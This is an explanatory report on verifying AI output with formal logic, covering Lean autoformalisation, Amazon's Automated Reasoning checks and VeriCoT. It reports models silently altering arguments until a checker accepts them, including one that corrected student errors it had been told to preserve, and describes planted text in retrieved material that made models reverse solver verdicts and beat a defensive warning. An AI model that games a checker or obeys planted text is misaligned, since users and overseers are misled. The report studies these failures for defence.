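Their deliberately faulty proof claims that p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that both factors are nonnegative. The theorem is true, but this proof is wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, while the claimed factorisation gives −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which the square is never negative and x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1.

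Given the faulty proof and asked to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles, ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, found the right multiplicities of the roots and returned a correct Lean proof. A user who checked only whether the code compiled would conclude that the original proof was correct.

A correct argument can also disappear this way. Another example concerns a symmetric matrix A, a square table of numbers that is unchanged when reflected in its diagonal. The theorem is that the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof first changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries of A are non-zero, which makes the sum plainly a sum of squares. The chatbot's Lean proof skipped the change of coordinates and used the fact that the sum is already the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. This is arguably the better proof, but it is useless as a check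 on the original, because a mistake in the change of coordinates would not have shown up in the Lean code.

### Four derivatives or five

Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper is about a function F of two variables that repeats with period 1 in each. The lemma solves the equation Nφ = F, where Nφ is the rate of change of φ in one fixed direction. It bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m using bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

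Both numbers come from the same sort of calculation, which is simplest when m = 0. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If the derivatives of F up to order d are bounded, the wave with frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|^d. Solving the equation divides each wave by a number that may be small, which can enlarge the wave by a factor of about |k|. So if four derivatives of F are bounded, each wave in the solution has size at most about 1/|k|³. These sizes have a finite sum, because in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough. The Lean code instead uses a general lemma that needs four derivatives to get terms of about 1/|k|⁴, and the code then needs a fifth to offset the division.

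The Lean theorem is weaker than the paper's estimate because it assumes more about F and concludes the same about φ. This doesn't affect the main theorem, since F has derivatives of every order and Lean accepted the whole proof with the weaker estimate. The paper's estimate also looks right, and the calculation is short enough to follow by hand. But Lean hasn't checked it, so a mathematician who wanted the four-derivative version for another purpose could not cite the Lean proof in support.

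### A different route to the pressure bound

In the other discrepancy, the argument changes as well as the result. At one point OpenAI's paper has to show that two solutions of the problem it constructs have the same velocity, meaning that the difference between their velocities, w, is zero. As part of this, the proof bounds the effect of the pressure near the edge of a region of size R.

In the paper, this bound depends on R and on a quantity B, which measures how large w is within the region. The bound in the Lean code also depends on A, which measures how sharply w varies from place to place. An earlier inequality in the paper bounds B in terms of A, but it can't be used to remove A, so the paper's bound doesn't follow from Lean's. But the Lean bound holds at every moment in the time interval, while the paper's holds only at almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues call the two bounds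 hard to compare.

The difference comes from how each proof handles the Riesz transform, which gives the pressure in terms of the velocity. The paper cites a published theorem that the transform is bounded in the L^{3/2} norm, a measure of a function's size. The Lean proof instead first applies a Sobolev inequality, which bounds the size of a function by the size of its derivative, and then needs only the corresponding bound in the L² norm, which is much easier to prove. A comes from the extra derivative. This may well be the sensible route for a system that has to prove in Lean everything it relies on.

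Bastounis and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra look for both mismatches, and each search took a little over three minutes. They told it in their prompts that they were worried about mistranslation, which encourages a model to report some. But it cited particular equations and lines of code, which they checked by hand, so the case doesn't rest on the model's opinion. They examined only two passages this closely in a paper of more than 120 pages, and nobody knows how much of the rest matches. They expect the Euler proof to have substantial mismatches too, but have only examined it in a preliminary way.

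The Lean theorem closest to Lemma 8.6 differs from the lemma. OpenAI could point out that it promised formalisations of its *results*, not of its arguments. That is fair for the main theorem, but Lemma 8.6 is also a result in the paper.

### What the loop rewards

These mismatches are to be expected from the usual way of producing a Lean proof. The system drafts one using the written proof as a guide, then revises it as needed until Lean accepts it.

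This loop never compares the draft with the written proof. If a written step is wrong, the system must repair it or find a way round it to finish. Replacing a correct step may also be the quickest way to finish if that step is awkward to formalise. Either change can earn Lean's approval, so the loop tends to remove from the draft the errors that a referee of the written proof would want to find.

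One remedy is to have a model translate the finished Lean proof back into prose and compare that with the paper, but this would require someone to establish that the translation matches the Lean code and that its argument matches the paper's. The first check is the original problem in reverse. The translation could still be worth having as a replacement for the paper. A mistake in it might mislead readers about why the theorem is true, but the theorem would still have a checked proof. At a meeting at the Royal Society in late October, Kevin Buzzard said that the AI labs were doing only one part of the job, according to Hindustan Times.

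### A number that may not exist

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could ever do the other part in full generality. Suppose a textbook describes a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one of them, p_e, and defines n_e as the least natural number n for which the equation

p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. She then defines r_e = 1/(n_e + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1.

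The algebra holds for any number, but r_e may not exist. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so neither n_e nor r_e exists. Lean can still accept a translation, because Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. This is a default value, like the one Mathlib supplies for the zeta function at s = 1. The code then has n_e = 0 and r_e = 1, and the theorem reduces to 4 = 4.

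On their view, a faithful translator must decline to translate the remark whenever r_e does not exist, so it has to determine, for each polynomial, whether n_e exists. The negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem implies that no algorithm can decide in general whether equations like these have solutions. Even a machine that could answer every such question would not be enough. It could try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first n without a solution, but if there were no such n it would search for ever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, when k is at least 9, no method can determine for every polynomial in the list whether n_e exists, even with such a machine. They get harder and harder versions, without limit, by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition. They call faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem".

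The mathematics looks right, but it supports much less than that phrase suggests. The theorem shows that no single method can give a correct answer for every member of an infinite family of polynomials. It doesn't show that any particular passage is untranslatable, and the example above took one line to settle. A real paper contains finitely many definitions, and its author has usually given some reason to think that the things defined exist. The theorem also allows a translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell". Bastounis and colleagues accept this, and say that a translator will have to give that answer in many cases.

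A translator can also avoid the question by making existence an explicit hypothesis: if some n has no solution, and r is 1/(n + 1) for the least such n, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is provable for every polynomial in the list, whether or not n_e exists. Mathlib has a version of the least-number function that requires a proof of existence. If the textbook takes r_e to exist, the conditional statement says less than the original, and the translator can instead write that there is such an n and that the equation holds for the resulting r. This statement is false when n_e doesn't exist, as the textbook's remark arguably is.

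Either way, the translator has kept the meaning without finding out whether the text is true. The undecidable question has not gone away, but it now belongs to whoever has to prove the statement. The impossibility result therefore depends heavily on the requirement that a translator refuse any passage about something that doesn't exist. (Philosophers since Russell and Strawson have disagreed about whether "the present King of France is bald" is false or has no truth value. The requirement makes most sense on the second view.)

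The limit also applies to people, who have no general method for solving these equations. A human translator who came across the textbook's remark would probably ask the author what she meant or add the hypothesis. The theorem doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, because neither involves an undefined quantity.

A much simpler example from Bastounis and colleagues seems more worrying in practice. A translator reads "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writes in Lean that there are infinitely many *prime* numbers. This mistake has nothing to do with undecidability. Lean will accept a proof of the statement about primes, so someone has to compare the two sentences to catch the error.

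### Meta's 26 textbooks

In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote a forum discussion in which Lean users were unimpressed by the results. Jack McCarthy examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. He wrote that he could not find a single one without a fatal error, and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry results the system had proved, about 60% of the book by Meta's count, were exactly those already in Mathlib. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced something useful.

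Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean community "swiftly refuted" Meta's claims. The detailed complaints they quote concern individual books and don't provide an error rate for all 26. The complaints are still damaging, because Meta's system didn't just check that Lean accepted the translations. It also checked them for fidelity and cheating, though other AI models did most of that checking.

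### False steps that come out true

ChatGPT's handling of the faulty polynomial proof is an example of a common failure that *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls silent correction, in which invalid reasoning is translated into a true formal statement. The paper uses "error induction" for the opposite failure, in which a valid step becomes a false statement. Like most papers, it uses "faithfulness" for what this report calls translation fidelity.

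Their method measures both without human translations to compare against. They took 12,784 single steps from mathematical solutions that human annotators had marked as free of errors, and had GPT-5.2 change each one slightly to make it invalid. Each system under test translated both versions into Lean statements. A separate model then tried to prove or refute every statement. If it proved the translation of an invalid step, the translation must have changed the meaning. This depends on the altered steps being invalid, and a panel of three models judged that 97.8% of them were. On a sample of 219, human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's judgement 95.9% of the time.

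One altered step had the premise 3^x = 5 and the number 51 in place of the original 45. When Kimina, a model built for autoformalisation, translated this step, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premises cannot all be true and any conclusion follows from them. When Kimina translated the original step, it correctly declared x to be a real number.

Cornish and colleagues tested four specialised models, including Kimina, and four general ones. All the specialised models silently corrected many errors. Goedel, which did best on valid steps, also silently corrected errors most often on the three hardest of the four problem sets. The general models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this much less, but they are also far larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialised training. The researchers suspect that silent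 correction is a side effect of training on correct Lean proofs, which would reward a translation for being provable, just as the loop does.

A good score on this test doesn't show that a system translates faithfully. A system could pass by translating every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1, and Cornish and colleagues recommend their benchmark only as one measure among others. A poor score is more informative, because the test counts no error when the proving model fails to settle a statement, so the true rate of mistranslation could be higher than the measured rate.

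Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, found the same pattern in mistakes that people made naturally. LeanSide is a tutoring system that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean and comments on each step. Experts reviewed all 137 proofs from 23 study sessions and judged that the system had mistranslated 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (19%). The overall rate of faithful translation, about 97%, therefore overstates the system's reliability on incorrect steps, which are the ones a checker most needs to translate correctly.

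In 12 cases, the failure occurred because the system kept revising its Lean statement until it compiled. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't match. Even the statement of such an equation won't compile in Lean, so the system's revisions corrected the student's mistake, though it had been instructed to preserve mistakes.

LeanSide also shows students a prose version of each Lean statement, written by a model that sees the code but not the student's own words. None of the students could have written such proofs in Lean, but they agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. This is fairly encouraging for back-translation judged by the student who wrote the proof, although the sample of mistranslated steps was small. The method helps less with a paper that a model wrote, since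 no person knows what each sentence was supposed to mean.

### Asking a model to compare the texts

If no author is available, a model might make the comparison instead, as in Meta's project. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current models do this. Its benchmark, FaithAlign, has 460 mathematical statements, each with a Lean version and the definitions and conventions needed to interpret both. Four experts spent about eight person-months linking phrases in the prose to the corresponding pieces of code. They marked 750 of the 4,982 links as defective.

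The defects can be subtle. One linear algebra textbook uses F for either the real or the complex numbers, a convention the author states well before the theorem in question. The Lean version of the theorem covered only the complex numbers. ProofNet, an earlier benchmark that experts put together, contained this version as the correct answer.

GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at locating defects, with a score of 47.8% on a measure that combines how many defects a model finds with how many of its reports are right. It found every defect in 34.3% of the defective items, and in only 4.5% of those with more than one. When the same answers were scored only on whether they implied the right overall verdict, faithful or unfaithful, Astra's accuracy was 93.1%. It can usually tell that something is wrong with a translation, but the translation may still be wrong after someone fixes everything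 it reports.

Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding text from some items. For 85 of these, the right answer is that one can't tell whether the translation is faithful, because that depends on a convention that was removed. Astra gave that answer only 28.2% of the time. Astra could do the mathematics. When the researchers supplied context that made the translation faithful, and separately context that made it unfaithful, it judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. Without context, it usually assumed a convention and gave a definite verdict. Bastounis and colleagues wanted a translator that abstains when it should, and this result shows that models often fail to do so even in cases that experts can recognise.

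### Keeping Euclid's steps

It may be easier to stop a system from replacing an argument than to detect the replacement afterwards. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, tried to prevent it for 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. Proposition 6 of Book I is that if two angles of a triangle are equal, so are the sides opposite them. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other and derives a contradiction. One can also prove it by flipping the triangle over and noticing that it fits on itself. Lean also accepts this second proof, which contains none of Euclid's reasoning.

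Their system, Pistis, splits the work into two stages:

1. A model divides the written proof into segments that each make a single assertion, and writes a Lean statement for every one. A human expert or another model confirms that the statements match the prose.
2. A proving model then works through the statements in order. It may add intermediate steps but may not change the statements, and a script checks that every proposition Euclid cites appears in the formal proof before the step that relies on it.

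If Pistis can't prove a step, it can try to prove the step's negation or look for a counterexample. A similar system for algebra would have caught the faulty polynomial proof, because the false factorisation would have been a separate statement, which setting x = 0 refutes. Likewise, Lemma 8.6 would have had to appear in Lean with four derivatives.

Fourteen reviewers compared Pistis's results with an earlier formalisation of Book I without knowing which was which. They preferred Pistis in 73.2% of the judgements about how well a formal proof represented the textbook's. The work also revealed 52 gaps in the written proofs. In 33 of them, a step relied on a stated assumption that automated tools could not prove at that point. Two others were wrong citations in the English edition, including one in the proof of Proposition 1 in Book III, which cuts a line in half but cites the proposition on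 cutting an angle in half. Pistis also refuted an AI-written proof that wrongly claimed an angle was a right angle.

Mao and colleagues argue that perfect fidelity is unattainable. Euclid writes "Let AB be greater" and leaves the opposite case to the reader, but a formal proof has to deal with that case, so Lean would reject a translation that matched his text exactly. They describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

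Most importantly, each Lean statement must mean the same thing as the sentence it formalizes. In Pistis, a human expert or another model has to check this, because a script can't. Euclid's sentences are short and mostly about points, lines, circles and angles, so a reader can compare them with the code quite quickly. The estimate in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper is also only one line, but to compare it with the Lean version, Bastounis and colleagues had to work out how the code represents derivatives and which quantities its constants may depend on.

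## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: answers tested against written rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that checks chatbots' answers to questions covered by a written policy, such as whether a cancelled flight earns a refund or who may take parental leave. Language models translate the policy into logic once and translate each answer as it arrives, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules. As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, a wrong translation can make a correct check worthless, and here every answer needs a new translation that usually nobody reads.

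In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers adhere to a customer's rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, give the fullest technical account in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. They call the system ARc.

### The test by negation

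A solver tests whether a conclusion follows from some premises by checking whether the premises and the *negation* of the conclusion can all be true at once. If they can't, the conclusion follows. If they can, the solver returns values that make them all true, as a counterexample.

For instance, y follows from "x or y" and "not x" because those two statements and "not y" can't all be true. If x is false, "x or y" requires y, which contradicts "not y".

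A hundred true-or-false variables have more than 10³⁰ combinations, too many to try one by one, so a solver picks a value for one variable, works out which other values that forces, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. ARc uses an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which also handles arithmetic. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chatbot approves a conventional mortgage with $30,000 down on a $350,000 house. The solver computes a down payment of 8.57%, compares it with the 20% minimum in the lender's policy, and rejects the answer.

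An and colleagues left "for every x" out of ARc's rules because policy documents, which people have to read, rarely contain complicated statements of that kind. This avoids the obstacle that Church and Turing found, but multiplying unknown whole numbers brings back Hilbert's tenth problem. In practice the service gives up on some policies with complicated arithmetic and returns "too complex", as AWS warns in AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*

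### A leave policy with an exception

Suppose a company has this policy, adapted from the examples in AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*:

> Full-time employees with more than 12 months' service may take parental leave, unless they are on probation. Nobody with 12 months' service or less may take it.

In the solver's language, which puts each operator before the things it applies to and writes "if … then" as `=>`, the rules are:

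```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12) (not isOnProbation))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)
(=> isOnProbation (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
(=> (<= tenureMonths 12) (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
```

Three full-time employees with 18 months' service ask the chatbot whether they can take parental leave. They differ in what they mention about probation, but the chatbot tells each of them, "Yes, you are eligible."

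| What the employee mentions | Rules, facts and "not eligible" | Rules, facts and "eligible" | Verdict on "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on probation | Can't all be true | Can all be true | Valid |
| On probation | Can all be true | Can't all be true | Invalid |
| Nothing about probation | Can all be true | Can all be true | Satisfiable |

For the first employee, the first rule makes her eligible, so adding "not eligible" produces a contradiction, which shows that the answer follows. The second rule makes the second employee ineligible, so the chatbot's answer contradicts the policy. The third employee's facts don't determine whether he is eligible, and the solver returns two scenarios, one in which he is on probation and one in which he isn't. The chatbot could use these scenarios to change its answer to "Yes, provided you are not on probation." ARc would treat that condition as another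 premise, and the new answer would be Valid.

The solver needs the second rule, even though a person would infer it from "unless". The first rule alone doesn't determine whether an employee on probation is eligible, so the check would return Satisfiable instead of Invalid for the wrong answer to the second employee.

A fourth verdict, Impossible, is for facts that contradict the rules. Anything follows from a contradiction, so both "yes" and "no" would pass the test by negation. ARc therefore looks for a contradiction before it tests the answer.

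### From a document to a verdict

To build the rules, a language model reads the policy one passage at a time. It proposes variables such as `tenureMonths`, a description of each, and rules that connect them. If the output isn't well-formed logic, the model receives the error and tries again. The system then combines the results, merging variables that seem to mean the same thing. It produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from one 274-page document.

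The customer's own experts can then review the rules, although AWS doesn't require this. ARc uses fixed templates to translate each rule into a kind of English for them, so that a language model can't introduce new mistakes at this stage. The experts can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect and judge scenarios that the solver generates. A "fidelity report", described in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, links every rule to the sentences in the document that support it.

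AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduces a tool that works out how to change a policy so that it passes the customer's tests. This is convenient, but the revised rules may pass every test and still differ from the document in places no test covers. Revising a Lean proof until it compiles has a similar weakness.

To check an answer, three language models independently translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions, using the policy's variables. The solver then compares the translations by meaning, so two models can write the same claim differently and still agree. The confidence score of a claim is the share of translations that logically imply it. Suppose an employee writes that she has worked at the company for two years. If two models set `tenureMonths` to 24 and the third sets it to 2, the score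 for the first reading is 2/3. By default, ARc requires all three to agree, so it returns "translation ambiguous" along with both readings.

Agreement can't detect a mistake that all three models make. AWS notes that if the description of `tenureMonths` is only "How long the employee has worked", a model may not convert years to months. Given that description, all three models could easily record two years as 2 instead of 24.

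A correct verdict also doesn't show that the translation was correct. If the models had written 16 months for an employee with 18, the leave policy would give the same result. According to *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on checking AI agents' actions, *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) presents a model trained to catch wrong translations that leave the verdict unchanged. In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling have a model generate concrete cases and use a solver to test the general translation against them.

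Once the translations agree, the solver returns its verdict along with the rules that prove or contradict the answer, or the two scenarios if the answer is undecided. The customer's application then determines whether to show the answer, have the chatbot rewrite it or ask the user for more information, since ARc doesn't block anything itself.

### A visit to the park

An and colleagues give an example in which the solver did better than two language models. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission with credits, which are sold in packs of five at 60 cents each and count as a dollar each. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot tells her it isn't enough.

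Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved that answer. With 40% off, $37.50 becomes $22.50, and the fee and tax bring it to $35.75. Both models assumed that credits could only make the visit more expensive, because using them reduces the discount. The solver found that credits make it cheaper. With 25% off and the fee, admission is $38.125, which she can pay with 15 credits (bought for $9) and $23.125 in cash. That comes to $32.125, or $35.34 with tax. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well find the cheaper option.

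ARc returned Satisfiable because the chatbot's "no" is true if she buys no credits. But she asked whether she *can* visit, and she can by buying credits, so the answer is wrong. The translation treats her choice to buy credits like a fact she forgot to mention.

The result also depends on what "the final expense" means. ARc applied the tax to the money she spends. If the tax applied to the admission fee instead, the same purchase would cost $35.94 and she couldn't afford it. The solver's arithmetic is right on either reading, but only the park can say which one it intended.

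### What Amazon's tests found

An and colleagues tested ARc on questions about long policy documents from the ConditionalQA dataset, where many answers hold only under certain conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and made most of their 186 bad examples by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a necessary condition or changing a yes to a no. They ran each of the 563 examples three times, for 1,689 decisions. No human reviewed the rules that ARc extracted for this test.

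The headline result is a "soundness" of 99.4%. This is neither of the earlier senses of the word. An and colleagues define it as one minus the share of *all* decisions that are false acceptances, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. The counts are more informative:

| Method | Correct answers confirmed (of 1,131) | False acceptances (of 558) | Share of approvals that were right |
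|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 93.2% |
| ARc, one translation only | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |
| LINC, an earlier system that also uses logic | 75 | 1 | 98.7% |

At its default setting, ARc failed to confirm 85% of the correct answers. LINC wrongly accepted only one answer, but it couldn't formalise the answer in 696 of the 1,689 cases.

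Requiring all three translations to agree removed 63% of the false acceptances that ARc made with one translation, but also 47% of the correct confirmations. Agreement is therefore some, but not very strong, evidence that a translation is right. Some of the remaining errors may come from the unreviewed rules, which agreement about the answer can't correct.

An approval from ARc was only slightly more likely to be right than one from the Claude grader, which approved far more answers. An and colleagues argue that their measure is still the relevant one, because a company with thousands of conversations a day cares about its total number of wrong approvals. ARc gave 10 wrong approvals and the Claude grader gave 49. Whether this reduction is worthwhile depends on what happens to the answers ARc doesn't approve. If staff have to handle them, a checker that defers most correct answers saves little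 work.

The share of approvals that are right also depends on how many of the answers are bad, which was a third in this test. If only one in twenty were bad and ARc's error rates stayed the same, about 99.4% of its approvals would be right. But Buliani and colleagues, writing for AWS's startup customers, claim that over 99% of Valid verdicts were correct on ConditionalQA itself. The figure in the ARc paper is 94.4%, so they seem to have mistaken the soundness score for the share of Valid verdicts that were correct.

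Having people review the rules appears to help. In a smaller study of Ryanair's refund policy, ARc confirmed 11 of 44 correct answers before the review and 20 afterwards, and its false acceptances fell from two to none. The review took several hours of work. But the test included only 18 bad answers, and a checker that wrongly approves one bad answer in ten would approve none of the 18 about 15% of the time. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while revising the rules.

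Having a chatbot rewrite its rejected answers also helps, at least as measured by ARc itself. On policies from six businesses, the share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of rewriting. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, whose truth had depended on something that neither the question nor the answer mentioned.

Amazon produced all of these figures itself. The mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make, as An and colleagues acknowledge. Their altered dataset isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly, and independent tests of the service are hard to find.

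### When the rules or facts are wrong

Many policies contain words like "reasonable" and "promptly". Suppose employees must report an illness promptly. ARc could create a true-or-false variable, `reportedPromptly`, but the language models would have to decide whether the next afternoon counts, and the solver would reason from whatever they decided. If all three models made the same judgment, it would have a confidence score of 1. The company could instead define "promptly" as within 24 hours. That would make the check precise, but it is a new rule, so whoever writes it needs the authority to do so.

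AWS has warned that automated reasoning isn't suitable for subjective decisions, in a post that HKU SPACE's *build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) reproduces. Logitext, a research system from *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026), keeps subjective clauses as ordinary text and has a language model judge them alongside the solver. This at least shows which parts of a verdict depend on the language model's judgment.

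Conflicting rules are easier to detect. Ryanair's policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then grants them to passengers denied boarding. Most readers would treat the second rule as an exception to the first, but in formal logic all the rules apply at once and none takes priority. ARc therefore returned Impossible for a passenger who had been denied boarding. The reviewers could see from this failure which two rules to fix.

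A rule added to correct a policy can contradict one already there. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a policy that wrongly grants leave to all full-time employees, and suggests adding a rule that those with 12 months' service or less are not eligible. If the old rule stays in place, the two rules contradict each other for every full-time employee in that group.

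A missing exception is more dangerous because it creates no conflict. If the translation of the leave policy dropped "unless they are on probation", the third employee's "yes" would be marked Valid, and so would the same answer to anyone else who didn't mention probation. Even if three models translated each answer perfectly, the error would recur until somebody compared the rules with the document or noticed a wrong approval. AWS recommends using a language model to rewrite long documents as simple if-then rules before uploading them, but warns that the model may drop important exceptions.

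The problem might be slightly easier to catch with the second employee, who said that he was on probation. Without the exception, the policy might have no variable for probation, and ARc would probably list that part of his message as untranslated. An application would have to check that list, because the verdict covers only what ARc translated. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be Valid.

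ARc also accepts whatever facts the user supplies. An employee with eight months' service who claims 18 will get a "yes" marked Valid, because the answer does follow from the rules and her claim. A company can reduce this problem by taking length of service from its own records. It also needs to make sure that the check runs. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* warns that, on two of the service's interfaces, a request without the right tags succeeds without being checked and returns no error.

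### The narration gap

In many systems that use a solver, a language model also writes the final answer after the solver finishes. Huang and Deng (2026) studied this step, which they call narration, in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*. They gave models a formula and a correct verdict on whether its clauses could all be true at once, and asked them to report the verdict and state the conclusion. The formulas had only eight or ten variables. A separate program could therefore confirm each verdict, by trying every combination if necessary, so any wrong conclusion was a mistake in the reporting.

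Under normal conditions, the five models tested almost always reported the result correctly. The researchers then planted misleading text in the formula or in a note beside it, as an attacker might do in a document that a chatbot retrieves. With this text present, the models stated the opposite conclusion in 61% of 480 trials. A warning to distrust the surrounding text reduced this to 14%, but a planted note written to counter the warning raised it to 43%.

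In more than half of the reversals, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion from it. A monitor that compared only the repeated verdict with the solver's would have missed these reversals. gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, never contradicted the verdict when a user pressed it to, but it reversed 91% of its conclusions when the researchers planted text. All five models were small and openly available, so the strongest systems may have very different rates.

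Huang and Deng's remedy is to take the language model out of the last step. If each verdict corresponds to one fixed answer, an ordinary program can print that answer, and planted text can no longer change it.

ARc works in a different order, checking an answer that the chatbot has already written. If the application shows exactly that text, no later step can reverse it. But a model could reverse the approved answer if it rewrites, shortens or explains it before the customer sees it. AWS recommends checking a rewritten answer again. Even then, the solver has checked only a translation of the answer, while the customer reads the original.

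## VeriCoT and LogicTrack: written reasoning tested step by step

ARc tests a chatbot's answer against rules that a company wrote in advance. Most questions have no such rules, but language models now often write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is called a chain of thought. Models solve many more problems when they write one, and developers have trained newer models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write long ones without being asked.

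A right answer is weak evidence that the chain of thought behind it was sound. Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025), in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, illustrate this with a puzzle about a video game. Every game on a list either won over the critics or sold a million copies. *Legend of Zelda* is on the list and did not win over the critics, so it must have sold a million copies. The faulty chain starts with the conclusion that the game did win over the critics, which contradicts the text. It then adds an unsupported rule that games that win over the critics sell a million copies, and so reaches the right answer.

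The researchers collected 1,409 chains of reasoning, containing 5,194 steps. Language models wrote some of the chains, and the researchers made the others by planting errors in correct proofs from existing datasets. They labelled whether each step was valid and whether it was grounded, meaning that each of its premises is in the text or is the conclusion of an earlier step. They call a step "sound" if it is both valid and grounded, although a grounded premise can be false if the text is wrong. In one set of 50 chains, Llama 2 gave the right answer 80% of the time, but only 41% of its steps were valid.

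### VeriCoT

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a system that tests every step of a chain with a solver. Most of them work at AWS, and one, Sam Bayless, also worked on ARc. VeriCoT has no policy to start from, so it builds a list of established statements as it goes through the chain. It handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into logic, reusing the vocabulary of earlier steps where possible. If several attempts fail, the step counts as *untranslatable*.
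2. The solver tests whether the step contradicts the list. If it does, the step counts as a *contradiction*.
3. If the step follows from the list, it passes and joins the list.
4. If it neither follows nor contradicts, the language model looks for premises that would support it, in the question, in the source document or in common sense. VeriCoT translates them, drops any that contradict the list, and has the solver test the step again. If the step still doesn't follow, it counts as *ungrounded*.

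A chain passes only if every step passes. In the paper's main example, a document says that a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The question is whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023.

| Step in the chain | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same statement | Question |
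| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. | Document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023. | None needed | |

The third step isn't what the document says, but it follows from the document, because anyone who is 18 or younger is under 21.

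According to the paper, if the second step had wrongly put Charlie at 15 or younger, VeriCoT would report a contradiction. By the paper's own formula, it would not, because the added premise makes Charlie at most 18, and a 14-year-old would satisfy both statements. To get a contradiction, VeriCoT would also need the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one, which makes Charlie 17 or 18. Without that premise, the step merely fails to follow, and the result depends on which premises the language model generates next.

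### How many chains passed

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three datasets, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model. ProofWriter contains small sets of invented facts and rules, BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA contains questions about American tax law.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
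| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers among chains that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Chains that passed with no search for premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Chains that passed after the model revised the failures | 60.1% | 33.4% | 25.2% |

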